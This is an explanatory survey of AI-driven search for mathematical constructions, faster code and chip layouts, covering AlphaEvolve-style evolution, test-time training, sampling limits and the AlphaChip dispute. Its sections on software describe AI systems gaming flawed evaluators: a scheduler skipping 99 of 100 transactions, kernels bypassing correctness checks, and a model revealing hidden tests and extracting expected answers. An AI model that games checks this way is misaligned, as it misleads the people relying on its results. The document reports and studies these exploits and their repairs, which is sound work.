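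An evaluator can test such a formula on many primes but not on all of them. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, wrote a proof, and another system, AlphaProof, turned it into a form that the proof checker Lean could verify. In four dimensions the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand. AlphaEvolve's first three-dimensional Nikodym sets used complicated surfaces, and the mathematicians found a better construction by simplifying the idea.

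AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem wrote the advice in the prompt. On a problem about cylinders that must all touch one another, a score based on the distances between them worked better than a count of the pairs that touched, which fits Silva's result about scores that reflect partial progress. Poorly designed evaluators also let AlphaEvolve score well without solving the problem.

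### How close the results come to the optimum

Zarankiewicz numbers are a useful test of how close such constructions come to the optimum, because mathematicians have proved upper bounds for many of them. One of these numbers is the most cells that can be filled in a grid of 11 rows and 21 columns without filling all nine cells where any three rows cross any three columns. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a grid with 116 of its 231 cells filled. An earlier proof had shown that the number could not exceed 116, so this construction settled its value.

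The researchers used OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, and spent $15 to $30 on each grid size. Of 44 sizes whose exact value was unknown, they found the exact value for three and gave lower bounds for the other 41. They also ran seven sizes with known exact values and matched only four. Some of the 41 new bounds are therefore probably below the optimum. In other cases the construction may be optimal and the upper bound too high.

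### Why repeated sampling slows down

The simplest way to use more computation is to ask a model for *N* independent solutions and keep the best. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For very large *N*, the expected best score is roughly

$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}$$

The formula gives slightly too high a value for practical numbers of attempts. A more exact calculation puts the best of 1,000 attempts about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, the best of a million about 4.9, and the best of a billion about 6.1. Going from a thousand attempts to a million therefore adds about 1.6 standard deviations, but going from a million to a billion adds only about 1.2.

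Real scores may not follow a normal distribution. They may have a ceiling, or a model may produce, once in a million attempts, a solution far better than its other scores would suggest. But the measured gains from drawing more samples also tend to be small. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, sampled up to 8,000 independent programs for each of five tasks. The last doubling of the sample improved the best score by 1.4% on a geometry problem, by no more than 3.6% on any task, and not at all on circle packing.

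Evolution weakens this limit by starting each new attempt from a good earlier one. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models in the same evolutionary loop on eight tasks. How often a model made small improvements explained about twice as much of the variation in final scores as its performance without the loop. The novelty of its suggestions explained almost none. The models were from the generation of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, so newer ones may behave differently.

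### Training the model during the search

AlphaEvolve gives its language model better examples as the search goes on, but the model's weights stay the same. ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover use the scores to train the model while it works on the problem, which can raise the average quality of its attempts.

If the quality of attempts is normally distributed, the best of 512 attempts is about 3.0 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 25,600 is about 4.1 above it. Making 50 times as many attempts therefore gains about one standard deviation. Training gains the same amount if it raises the average attempt by one standard deviation and leaves the spread unchanged. Gaining a further standard deviation by sampling would take over 100 times as many attempts again.

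*ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su et al., 2025) trained small open models in this way, generating 512 programs at each step. One task was to pack 26 circles into a square of side 1 so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. A model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 2.35 after 200 steps with training, but only 2.10 after 600 steps without it. An 8-billion-parameter model got close to the record with or without training, which changed only the fifth decimal place. Each average comes from three runs.

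The small model also did better on problems it had not trained on, which suggests that it learned something about improving programs in general. When every attempt had to start from the original program, training produced worse results than no training. The model needs intermediate solutions to build on, because a jump from the original program to a record-breaking one is so unlikely that the model almost never receives a reward for it.

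TTT-Discover, which Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) present in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, also changes what the training rewards. Standard reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, but a discovery needs only one excellent attempt. The system instead maximises

$$J_\beta = \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]$$

where *R* is the reward, 𝔼 is the average over attempts, and β controls how much the best attempts count. Compare a cautious model that always scores 1 with a risky one that scores 5 a tenth of the time and otherwise 0. The cautious model has the higher average, 1 against 0.5. With β = 2, however, it gets *J* = 2 and the risky model gets about 7.7. When choosing an earlier solution to build on, TTT-Discover likewise looks at the best result that came from it, where AlphaZero's search would use the average.

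A run makes 50 × 512 = 25,600 attempts and costs about $500. Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared it with independent sampling and with OpenEvolve, giving each the same open model and the same number of attempts. Besides the circles, the table below covers three problems:

- *Minimum overlap:* split the numbers from 1 to 2*n* into two equal groups and subtract each number in one from each number in the other. The aim is to keep the most common difference as rare as possible.
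- *Lowest peak:* the problem about adding two random numbers, on which Georgiev and colleagues measured costs.
- *Flatness:* a related measure of how even the distribution of the sum is, which would be 1 if it were perfectly flat.

| Method | Minimum overlap (lower is better) | Lowest peak (lower is better) | Flatness (higher is better) | 26 circles (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human result | 0.380927 | 1.50973 | 0.9414 | 2.634 |
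| AlphaEvolve | 0.380924 | 1.50317 | 0.9610 | 2.635983 |
| Best of 25,600 samples | 0.380906 | 1.51004 | 0.9344 | not tested |
| OpenEvolve, 25,600 attempts | 0.380965 | 1.50719 | 0.9449 | not tested |
| ThetaEvolve | not tested | 1.50313 | 0.9469 | 2.635983 |
| TTT-Discover | 0.380876 | 1.50287 | 0.9591 | 2.635983 |

Training beat independent sampling on all three problems where the two had equal numbers of attempts. The comparison with OpenEvolve is less fair, because OpenEvolve's long prompts often left the model too little room to finish its answer. ThetaEvolve's figure for the lowest peak came from a run that started from AlphaEvolve's solution, so it is less impressive than it looks. When ThetaEvolve started instead from the program that AlphaEvolve used, it reached 1.5068.

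The gains are small in absolute terms, and their importance depends on how much improvement is still possible. For the minimum overlap problem, mathematicians have proved that the answer cannot be below 0.379005. TTT-Discover's improvement on the best human result closes less than 3% of the gap between that result and the bound. Plain sampling with a newer model also beat AlphaEvolve on this problem. On the circle-packing problem, three systems reached the same value to six decimal places. This may be the optimum, but nobody has proved it.

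### Comparisons with simpler methods

Classical optimisation can compete with AI search at packing hexagons. Timo Berthold and colleagues wrote the problem as a set of equations and inequalities and gave it to general-purpose solvers. According to Kravatskiy and colleagues, the solvers fitted 11 hexagons into a larger hexagon with a side of 3.9249, smaller than AlphaEvolve's 3.9301.

ImprovEvolve, which holds the record of 3.9245, combines the two approaches. A language model writes three functions, which create a starting packing, improve a packing and disturb a packing. A fixed procedure called basin-hopping then disturbs the best packing, improves the result and keeps it if it is at least as good. The disturbances start large, shrink, and then start large again. One run took about ten hours on a single machine.

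The record packing resembles AlphaEvolve's, so AlphaEvolve had found a good arrangement but had not fully adjusted it. Kravatskiy and colleagues then used the program they had evolved for 11 hexagons on other numbers of hexagons. It beat the solvers' results for 12, 15 and 16 hexagons but did worse for 14, 17 and 23. After an expert edited its optimisation code, it matched the solvers for 14 and beat them for 17 and 23. An expert also adapted their program for the flatness problem. Starting from AlphaEvolve's solution, the adapted program raised the result from 0.9610 to 0.9626.

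It is also unclear how much the evolution contributes. Kravatskiy and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro's initial programs were already competitive. They say this agrees with *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, by Gideoni and colleagues.

Researchers usually compare search methods by the number of programs they try. Oved and colleagues argue for counting tokens instead, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In evolutionary search, the prompt contains earlier programs and keeps growing, so one attempt uses 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, while an independent sample uses 4,000 to 6,000. An equal number of attempts therefore gives evolution about six times as many tokens.

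One study replayed 600 evolutionary runs, covering three methods and five tasks, and gave independent sampling the same number of tokens. It also removed programs that had exploited flaws in the scoring. Evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 comparisons and lost one. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it won by 23% to 28%. The goal of that problem is to arrange points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Good solutions to it apparently keep improving with further edits.

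A margin of 5% can matter in mathematics. On circle packing, AlphaEvolve's record beat the human one by less than 0.1%, while two of the methods beat sampling by 4%. The evolutionary runs were still improving at the end of the comparison, when sampling had nearly stopped improving, so a larger budget would probably have favoured evolution. Oved and colleagues show that part of the reported advantage came from spending more, but refinement is clearly useful on some problems.

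*Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with smaller models. With 128 calls to the model, refining solutions over several rounds beat a single batch of samples by up to about a tenth of the score range. When identical runs were repeated ten times, they reliably did well on circle packing, but on two other problems several got stuck at poor solutions.

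Most papers report only the best of an unstated number of runs, so readers cannot see how much results vary between runs. The FunSearch paper is an exception and reports that 4 of 140 runs succeeded. The amount of search behind published results also ranges from about 150 calls to more than 200,000 programs, so readers cannot tell from a table of records which method is most efficient.

Smith's experiment found even less benefit from elaborate loops. He had built a system in which a model forms a hypothesis, predicts the result, writes code, tests it and explains any difference. He registered a test plan in advance, then compared ten versions of the loop with one-shot samples from the same model. Seven failed to beat the samples, and the full version did worse than sampling while using seven to eight times as many tokens. The experiment was one independent researcher's work on patterns in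 DNA, so it is only indirect evidence about mathematics.

### Problems that need new ideas

Georgiev and colleagues concluded in 2025 that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that are within reach of current mathematics but were missed because nobody had spent the time to find the right combination of standard ideas. They thought it was probably the wrong tool for problems that need "genuinely new, deep insights". Their conclusion was about AlphaEvolve, not about whether AI in general can solve such problems.

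General reasoning models have since produced results that AlphaEvolve was not designed to find. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani et al., 2026) lists several. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 found a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. An unreleased Claude model proved that more than two thirds of the non-trivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on the critical line and are simple. OpenAI's Astra model resolved or advanced ten long-standing problems.

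The two Claude results differ in how they can be checked, which matters for Wei's claim. The counterexample is a construction that a computer can check by algebra. The theorem about zeros covers infinitely many cases, so no search that scores one object at a time could establish it. A formal proof checker can verify a finished proof, but it returns only yes or no, the weakness Keles pointed out.

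It is harder to say whether such results contain deep new insights or unexpected combinations of known ideas. Smith thinks his own agents sampled and recombined what they had learned in training. Even if he is right, enough recombination can evidently settle problems that experts had left open.

*OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) collects 110 mathematical problems that were open at the start of 2026 and had a solution by September. One is Sendov's conjecture, about the roots of polynomials, which was also among the 67 problems that Georgiev and colleagues had tried. According to the published material, AI supplied the key mathematics in 55 of the 110. The share rose from 14 of 34 in the first half of the year to 41 of 76 in the next three months. The team found some of the problems through announcements of AI solutions, which inflates the share, and the list excludes failed attempts.

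Yao and colleagues tested seven AI agents on 40 problems from this list. Under a standard budget and without outside sources, each agent solved between zero and seven. With access to the live web, they solved up to 27, almost always after downloading the published solution. The test also included ten problems listed as still open, and no agent solved any of these without finding a published solution. The agents often gave up on hard problems long before their time ran out.

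Wang, Motwani and their co-authors built a test of 113 mostly unsolved problems whose answers a program can check. Most leading models score below 10%, although GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each produced three new results. For some problems, the program only compares a proposed formula with a numerical value to at most 20 digits, so a match is strong evidence but not a proof.

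## Faster software and the exploitation of flawed tests

Program speed looks like an ideal target for AI. A computer can time a program in seconds, many computers can do so at once, and any two programs that do the same job can be ranked by running time. Most improvements show up in the score immediately. A faster program also saves money as soon as somebody installs it, whereas a tighter packing of hexagons has few uses.

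The program must also give the right answers, which is harder to check than its speed. Timing it takes a single run, but testing it completely would take a run on every possible input. A function of two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, so tests can cover only a tiny sample. A search that rewards speed may therefore select programs that save time by giving wrong answers outside that sample.

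### Large and small speed-ups

Google already uses several improvements that AlphaEvolve found. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), a new rule for scheduling jobs in data centres recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also made a kernel (a small program that does one operation on an AI chip) in the Gemini models 23% faster, and FlashAttention, a kernel for transformer models, up to 32.5% faster. The Spanner database now writes 20% less data to storage for each request (Google DeepMind, 2026). These are the company's own figures, but the scheduling rule had run on real jobs for over a year when Google announced it, which is a harder test than a benchmark.

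Anthropic reports a much larger speed-up on an internal test. It gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the average speed-up at about 3 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. A 52-fold speed-up means at least 98% of the original running time was avoidable. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it does not represent a real-world training speed-up.

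Code that people have already optimised has much less room for improvement. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2. AI agents set four recent records, according to an April post by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

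In a July study, METR (2026) gave agents the code behind a record of 85.56 seconds and let each run spend up to $10,000 over five days. Claude Opus 4.8 made the code about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. METR roughly estimates that human contributors need 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour, for each 1%, so people could have made the same gains for about $2,500 to $3,750. METR thinks its set-up was inefficient, since experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. The models and tasks differ from Anthropic's, but the gap between Anthropic's 52-fold speedup and METR's 1.5% is probably mostly due to how much room for improvement the starting code had.

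### What limits a speed-up

Nobody knows how much further the hexagon result can be improved, but one can often calculate a program's minimum running time, because a chip has maximum rates for doing arithmetic and moving data.

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second when it multiplies matrices of 16-bit numbers. Multiplying two 8,192×8,192 matrices by the standard method takes 1.1 × 10¹² operations, so it needs at least 1.1 milliseconds. If a kernel already does this in 1.4 milliseconds, rewriting it with the same method can make it at most about 1.3 times as fast.

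For other jobs, memory speed sets the limit. The H100 moves about 3.35 × 10¹² bytes a second to or from its main memory. To add two lists of a billion 16-bit numbers, it must read four billion bytes and write two billion, which takes at least 1.8 milliseconds. The additions take only a small fraction of that time.

These minimums apply to a particular method, so a better algorithm can lower them. Strassen's algorithm multiplies matrices using fewer multiplications than the standard method, and FlashAttention is fast because it keeps intermediate results on the chip instead of sending them to main memory and back. But finding a better algorithm is harder than tuning the code.

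The rest of the program sets another limit. Suppose an improvement makes one part of a program *s* times as fast, and that part used to take a fraction *f* of the running time. Amdahl's law gives the speed-up of the whole program:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If one part of a program takes 60% of the running time, doubling that part's speed makes the whole program 1.43 times as fast. Making the part ten times as fast makes the program 2.17 times as fast. Even if the part took no time at all, the program would be only 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as fast, because the other 40% would take as long as before.

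Google's 23% faster kernel reduced Gemini's training time by 1%. By the formula, the kernel must have taken about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. Anthropic reports a similar effect among its staff, where human review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the company's code.

### IBM's study of search budgets

With a fixed amount of computation, a search for better programs can make more independent runs or take more steps within each run. In *Evolution or Illusion*, Oved, Pony and colleagues at IBM (2026) measured how much this choice matters. They tested three evolutionary strategies, EvoX, OpenEvolve and AdaEvolve, all with the language model GPT-5-mini. Each strategy made 40 runs of 200 iterations on each of five tasks, or 8,000 proposed programs per task.

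Three of the tasks came from computer systems: scheduling requests to language models, sending data cheaply to many destinations, and ordering database transactions. The other two were circle packing and the Heilbronn problem. The team used the logs to calculate the expected best score for every combination of runs and iterations. The table gives the expected score of one full run, then the best score from all 40 runs. Higher scores are better on every task.

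| Task | EvoX | OpenEvolve | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model requests | 26.254 → 26.256 | 26.240 → 26.256 | 26.285 → 26.788 |
| Sending data (thousandths) | 1.19 → 1.82 | 1.33 → 1.52 | 1.50 → 1.59 |
| Transactions | 4,255 → 4,386 | 4,229 → 4,973 | 4,766 → 21,277 |
| Circle packing | 2.6141 → 2.6360 | 2.5472 → 2.6234 | 2.6137 → 2.6358 |
| Heilbronn (hundredths) | 2.955 → 3.523 | 2.931 → 3.388 | 3.039 → 3.498 |

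On the data-sending task, EvoX is the worst strategy with one run and the best with 40. On the Heilbronn problem, AdaEvolve leads at first, but EvoX overtakes it as the number of runs increases. Researchers in this field usually report one to three runs, so they could easily identify the wrong strategy as the best.

The best way to divide the budget also varied. With about 800 programs on the language-model task, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 iterations and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. With the full budget, EvoX gained nothing on that task after 60 iterations, and AdaEvolve gained nothing on the transaction task after 40, but most other combinations of method and task kept improving past 130.

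### The scheduler that skipped 99 transactions in 100

AdaEvolve scored 21,277 on the transaction task, more than four times any other strategy's score, but its program hardly does the task. The program is an *evaluator exploit*, a candidate that scores well through a flaw in the evaluator without doing the task.

The task is to put 100 database transactions in an order that finishes them all as soon as possible. The evaluator measures the makespan, which is the total time the schedule takes over three such workloads, and calculates

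$$\text{score} = \frac{10^6}{1 + \text{makespan}}$$

EvoX's best program had a makespan of 227, for a score of 4,386. Before scoring a schedule, the evaluator checks that no transaction appears twice, but it doesn't check that all 100 are there. A schedule that contains only transaction 17 therefore passes.

AdaEvolve's program schedules one transaction per workload and skips the other 99. Its makespan is 46, which gives a score of 10⁶/47 = 21,277. OpenEvolve's best program also skips transactions, leaving out about 45 from one workload. Only EvoX's best program schedules every transaction, and it comes last in the official ranking.

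The exploit distorts the other results for this task. Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found it. If both scored 21,277, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, so AdaEvolve's lead with a single run also came from the exploit. The exploit probably also caused the plateau at 40 iterations, because a program that schedules one transaction has almost nothing left to improve.

More search makes finding an exploit more likely, because only one run has to succeed. If each run has a 5% chance of finding one, as 2 in 40 suggests, the chance that at least one of *n* runs does is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 14% for three runs and 87% for 40. The search then selects the exploit because it scores higher than every legitimate program.

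### The optimiser's curse

Even without exploits, the best score in a large search is usually higher than the candidate's true performance, because the highest of several noisy measurements tends to be one that random error has raised. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimiser's curse in 2006.

Suppose five programs all take exactly 100 seconds, but the timer reads 98 or 102 with equal probability. A single reading averages 100. The lowest of the five readings is 98 unless all of them are 102, which happens once in 32 times, so it averages 98.1. The winning program looks almost 2% faster than the others, but a second timing would again average 100.

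In METR's speedrun study, the running best times of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 showed steady progress. But METR re-ran every solution reported as progress, at least 40 times each, and found no improvement in the two models' final programs.

A few runs are enough to measure a large speedup, but the number needed grows quickly as the program nears its optimum and the gains shrink. Averaging *n* runs divides the noise by √*n*, so detecting a gain one tenth the size takes 100 times as many runs. For the speedrun, 40 runs of about 86 seconds on eight chips take 7.6 chip-hours. At that rate, timing the roughly 650 variants GPT-5.5 produced would take about 5,000 chip-hours.

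Extra runs do nothing about exploits. A program that skips 99% of its work does so every time.

### Exploits in kernels and capability tests

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that combines language models with evolutionary search to write kernels for Nvidia chips. Sakana claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch, the standard software for this kind of work. Clark (2025) recounts in *Import AI 401* that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that they had bypassed the correctness check through a flaw in how the evaluator handled memory. In an apology reproduced in Hackster's *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, Sakana said it had closed many of the loopholes, had found other exploits in the benchmark's tasks, and was revising its paper and results.

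The benchmark KernelBench has had similar trouble. *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists the common exploits. Some submissions contain a new kernel but never call it. Others do nothing and pass because the evaluator reads their output from memory that still holds the correct answer. The lab now offers a guideline for judging whether a claimed speed is plausible. Hardware limits help with that judgement, because a kernel that appears to beat the chip's minimum time for the work must have skipped some of it.

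Exploits also make it hard to measure what a model can do. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need to do software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In June 2026, METR tried to estimate this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up (METR, 2026). METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. On one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

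| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

The first row penalises the model on tasks it might have solved honestly, and the last credits it with tasks it may be unable to solve. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

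### The ceiling on resampling

Repeated sampling can work very well with a good checker. The accuracy of AlphaCode, an AI system for programming problems, rose from close to 0% with one attempt to over 15% with a thousand and over 30% with a million, according to a paper by Sayash Kapoor, Benedikt Stroebl, Arvind Narayanan and others, quoted in a METR review of capability metrics.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan have also argued that such gains have a ceiling when the checker is imperfect. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt. Correct solutions always pass the tests, and wrong ones pass with probability *f*. If someone samples until a solution passes, the probability that it is correct is

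$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

The number of attempts does not appear in the formula, so further sampling cannot raise the result. With *p* = 10% and *f* = 5%, the result is 69%. On a harder problem with *p* = 1%, it falls to 17%, and better tests that reduce *f* to 0.5% would bring it back up to 67%. Harder problems therefore need more reliable checkers. This also weakens the argument that unlimited computation makes Wei's claim trivially true, because a search that stops at the first accepted answer may stop at a wrong one.

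Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, argue that widening a search can even make its results worse. In their model, a pool of *n* candidates contains one that is right. It is better than the others by Δ, and each score includes random noise with standard deviation σ. Luck raises the best-scoring wrong candidate by about σ√(2 ln(*n* − 1)), which exceeds Δ once the pool is larger than

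$$\hat{n} = 1 + e^{\Delta^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

If Δ is twice the noise, the limit is about 8 candidates. If it is four times the noise, the limit is about 3,000.

The team tested this on three small language models that answered reasoning questions step by step. At each step the search kept the *k* best of *k*² possible continuations. When it ranked them by the model's own confidence in its text, widening the search from *k* = 1 to *k* = 4 lowered Llama's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points and Mistral's by 3.9, and left Qwen's about the same. When it used a separately trained scorer, the same widening raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points.

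The benefit of a better scorer is clearer than the harm from a wider search, since Llama's accuracy at *k* = 4 had a standard error of 3.4 points. The formula also assumes that a larger pool still contains only one right candidate. If the share of right candidates stayed the same as the pool grew, and noise affected all scores equally, a larger pool would not make the top-scoring candidate less likely to be right. A larger pool does harm when the scorer's errors favour wrong candidates, as they do when a candidate exploits a flaw in the scorer. Dalal and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment of this kind by Gao and others, in which using an imperfect reward model to pick the best of *N* answers lowered the true quality of the chosen answer once *N* was large enough.

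### What it costs to repair an evaluator

People can repair a flawed evaluator and run the search again. Wafer, a start-up that works on AI-written kernels, argues that exploits are no reason to give up, because every attempt to exploit an evaluator also tests its defences. It added a check that runs a kernel repeatedly and rejects it if any bit of the output changes, which catches kernels that read memory they should not. IBM's transaction task needs a simpler repair, a check that the schedule contains all 100 transactions.

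Such repairs are quick once somebody knows about the flaw, but finding it can take much longer. Only 2 of AdaEvolve's 40 runs exposed the missing check in the transaction task, and other researchers had already used that evaluator. One way to detect unknown exploits is to score programs on tasks that the search never sees, as *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* does for thousands of runs. A program that does well only on the visible tasks is suspect, but somebody has to build the hidden tasks and protect them.

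Sometimes engineers can verify a result much more thoroughly. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the system simplified a circuit in Google's AI chips without changing its function. Google DeepMind required strict verification that the new design still worked correctly. Few large programs have a specification precise enough for such verification.

METR's speedrun study shows how much work a less formal repair can take. After several rounds of watching agents try to cheat, METR made these changes:

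- It split the code in two, so that agents could edit the training program but not the timer or the accuracy test.
- It checked that the model was untrained when the clock started, to stop agents from loading a finished one.
- It made the training program hand over the model's raw predictions and calculated the accuracy itself, so that agents could not report a false figure.

Even then, some changes passed every test without being real improvements. One version of the program stopped updating part of the network once it was within about 0.001 of the target. This saved time on the contest's exact target, but the speedrun's maintainer judged it too brittle to accept. He would have accepted about 70% of the agents' ideas, and those ideas accounted for roughly 60% of the speed-up from Claude Opus 4.8 and half of the speed-up from GPT-5.5. He also described the changes as mostly "fiddling with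 knobs" and less useful for other models, which the contest's timer does not measure.

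## Chip layout and engineering design by simulation

Timing a program takes seconds, but evaluating a chip layout takes many hours, and the final test of a wing or an antenna requires building it. Engineers therefore search with a faster, approximate score. The search can find a good design only if that score still tracks real quality among the best candidates.

### Why a chip layout is slow to evaluate

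A chip can contain millions of standard cells, tiny circuits that each do one simple operation, and often hundreds of *macros*, which are much larger and mostly hold memory. Macro placement means deciding where the macros go. The cells then fill the remaining space. A badly placed macro requires longer wires, which use more power and delay signals.

Every signal on a chip has to arrive before the next tick of the clock. If the clock ticks every 1.3 nanoseconds and a signal needs 1.4, the signal is 0.1 nanoseconds late. Engineers add up how late the signals are at each point where they arrive, and if the total is zero, the chip can run at its intended speed.

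They can't calculate this total, or the power consumption, from the macro positions alone. Software first has to place the cells, distribute the clock signal and route the wires. In *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2020) say this takes many hours per layout, and sometimes more than a day. They also estimate that reinforcement learning needs hundreds of thousands of examples. At ten hours each, 100,000 evaluations in sequence would take 114 years.

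### Google's reinforcement-learning method

Google's system, later named AlphaChip, places macros one at a time on a grid, starting with the largest. The *state* describes the chip's connections, the macros placed so far, the next macro and the grid cells where it would fit. The *action* is the choice of a grid cell. On a grid of 30 rows and 30 columns, a typical size in the 2020 paper, a processor's 133 macros have 900¹³³, or about 10³⁹³, possible assignments to cells, but most are useless because macros overlap.

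Once all the macros are down, a quick method places the standard cells in clusters. It treats the connections as springs that pull linked components together. The system then receives its only reward, which is the negative of a proxy cost. In the public code, with the weights that later tests used, the cost is

$$\text{cost} = W + \tfrac{1}{2}D + \tfrac{1}{2}C$$

*W* is an estimate of wire length, *D* measures how densely the components are packed, and *C* measures how many wires need to run through the same space. To estimate wire length, the program draws the smallest rectangle around the points that a connection must join, and adds its width to its height. For points at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 5), that gives 3 + 5 = 8. It then adds up the results for all the connections, with some adjustments for scale.

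The formula leaves out timing and power. Google's researchers relied on the fact that shorter wires usually improve both.

The system can also learn from earlier chips. The researchers pre-trained it on 20 blocks (sections of a chip) from Google's AI processors, called TPUs, and then fine-tuned it on each new block. In their 2020 tests, this produced better layouts in less time than training from scratch.

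In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (*Nature*, 2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues claimed that their method took under six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those of human experts in power, performance and area. They also claimed that it beat RePlAce, an academic placement program, and simulated annealing. Annealing makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that improve it. It also keeps some that make the layout worse, but fewer as the search goes on, which helps it escape dead ends. In the 2020 version of the comparison, annealing ran for 18 hours, but its wires were 14.4% longer and its congestion 24.1% higher than the new method's.

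### The dispute over the results

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues tested Google's public code at the University of California, San Diego, and had to reconstruct some missing parts (*Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, 2023). Based on their results, *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (Markov, 2024) ranks a commercial placer from Cadence first for layout quality, simulated annealing second and Google's method third.

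Markov argues that the *Nature* paper compared reinforcement learning with a weak version of annealing. A second team at Google gave annealing two more kinds of move and a better starting layout, and found that it usually beat reinforcement learning in less time. He also objects that the paper's main results covered only five private TPU blocks, with no details of how many macros each contained or how large they were. Because the proxy leaves out timing, he doubts that the method caused the reported timing improvements.

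Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, reply that the San Diego team had not run the method that *Nature* described:

- It skipped pre-training, which Goldie and her co-authors compare to testing AlphaGo on its first ever game of Go. On the open-source processor Ariane, an untrained system took 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one produced in six.
- It used 26 processes to collect experience instead of 512, and 8 graphics processors instead of 16.
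- It stopped training too early on at least four of the six test cases.
- It tested 45- and 12-nanometre designs, while Google's were below 7 nanometres. Wiring gets congested at lower densities on newer chips, so the proxy's weights may need adjusting for older ones.

They also reject the second Google team's paper, because an internal committee had found that its data did not support its conclusions.

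Both sides have a stake in the answer. Goldie and her co-authors are defending their own method, and Kahng helped to write RePlAce. Goldie and colleagues say that Markov co-wrote the second Google team's paper and works for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and that his article disclosed neither. Markov also repeated allegations of research misconduct, which they deny. *Nature* reviewed their paper after publication and added an addendum in 2024, but did not retract the paper.

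One of Markov's points, that the published method used component positions from commercial software when it grouped the cells, now looks minor. The San Diego team first found that this improved important results by 7% to 10%, but saw no benefit in a later test with newer code. Google's researchers removed the step on one TPU block and saw almost no difference.

### A second test, with pre-training

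*An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, by the same San Diego team, answers most of Google's objections. A peer-reviewed journal accepted it in December 2025. The team started from the pre-trained model that Google had released in 2024, used 256 processes to collect training data, trained for twice as long as suggested and added 7-nanometre designs. It still used 8 graphics processors, citing a paper by Google researchers that recommended this set-up.

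The table shows the results for BlackParrot, a processor with 220 macros, at 45 nanometres. Lower is better in every column. The last column counts one graphics processor as ten ordinary processors and leaves out Google's pre-training.

| Method | Proxy cost | Wire length (m) | Power (mW) | Total lateness (ns) | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 | 4,569 | 1,487 | 21,507 |
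| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 4,512 | 3,013 | 896 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | 4,485 | 868 | 0.31 |
| Cadence | 1.024 | 23.1 | 4,429 | 356 | 2.64 |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 | 4,470 | 322 | not applicable |

Annealing's layout has the best proxy cost but the worst timing, and the human expert's layout is the reverse. The expert's proxy cost is high because of density and congestion, but the routing software completed all five layouts without breaking any design rules. Much of the congestion that annealing and AlphaChip worked to remove was therefore harmless.

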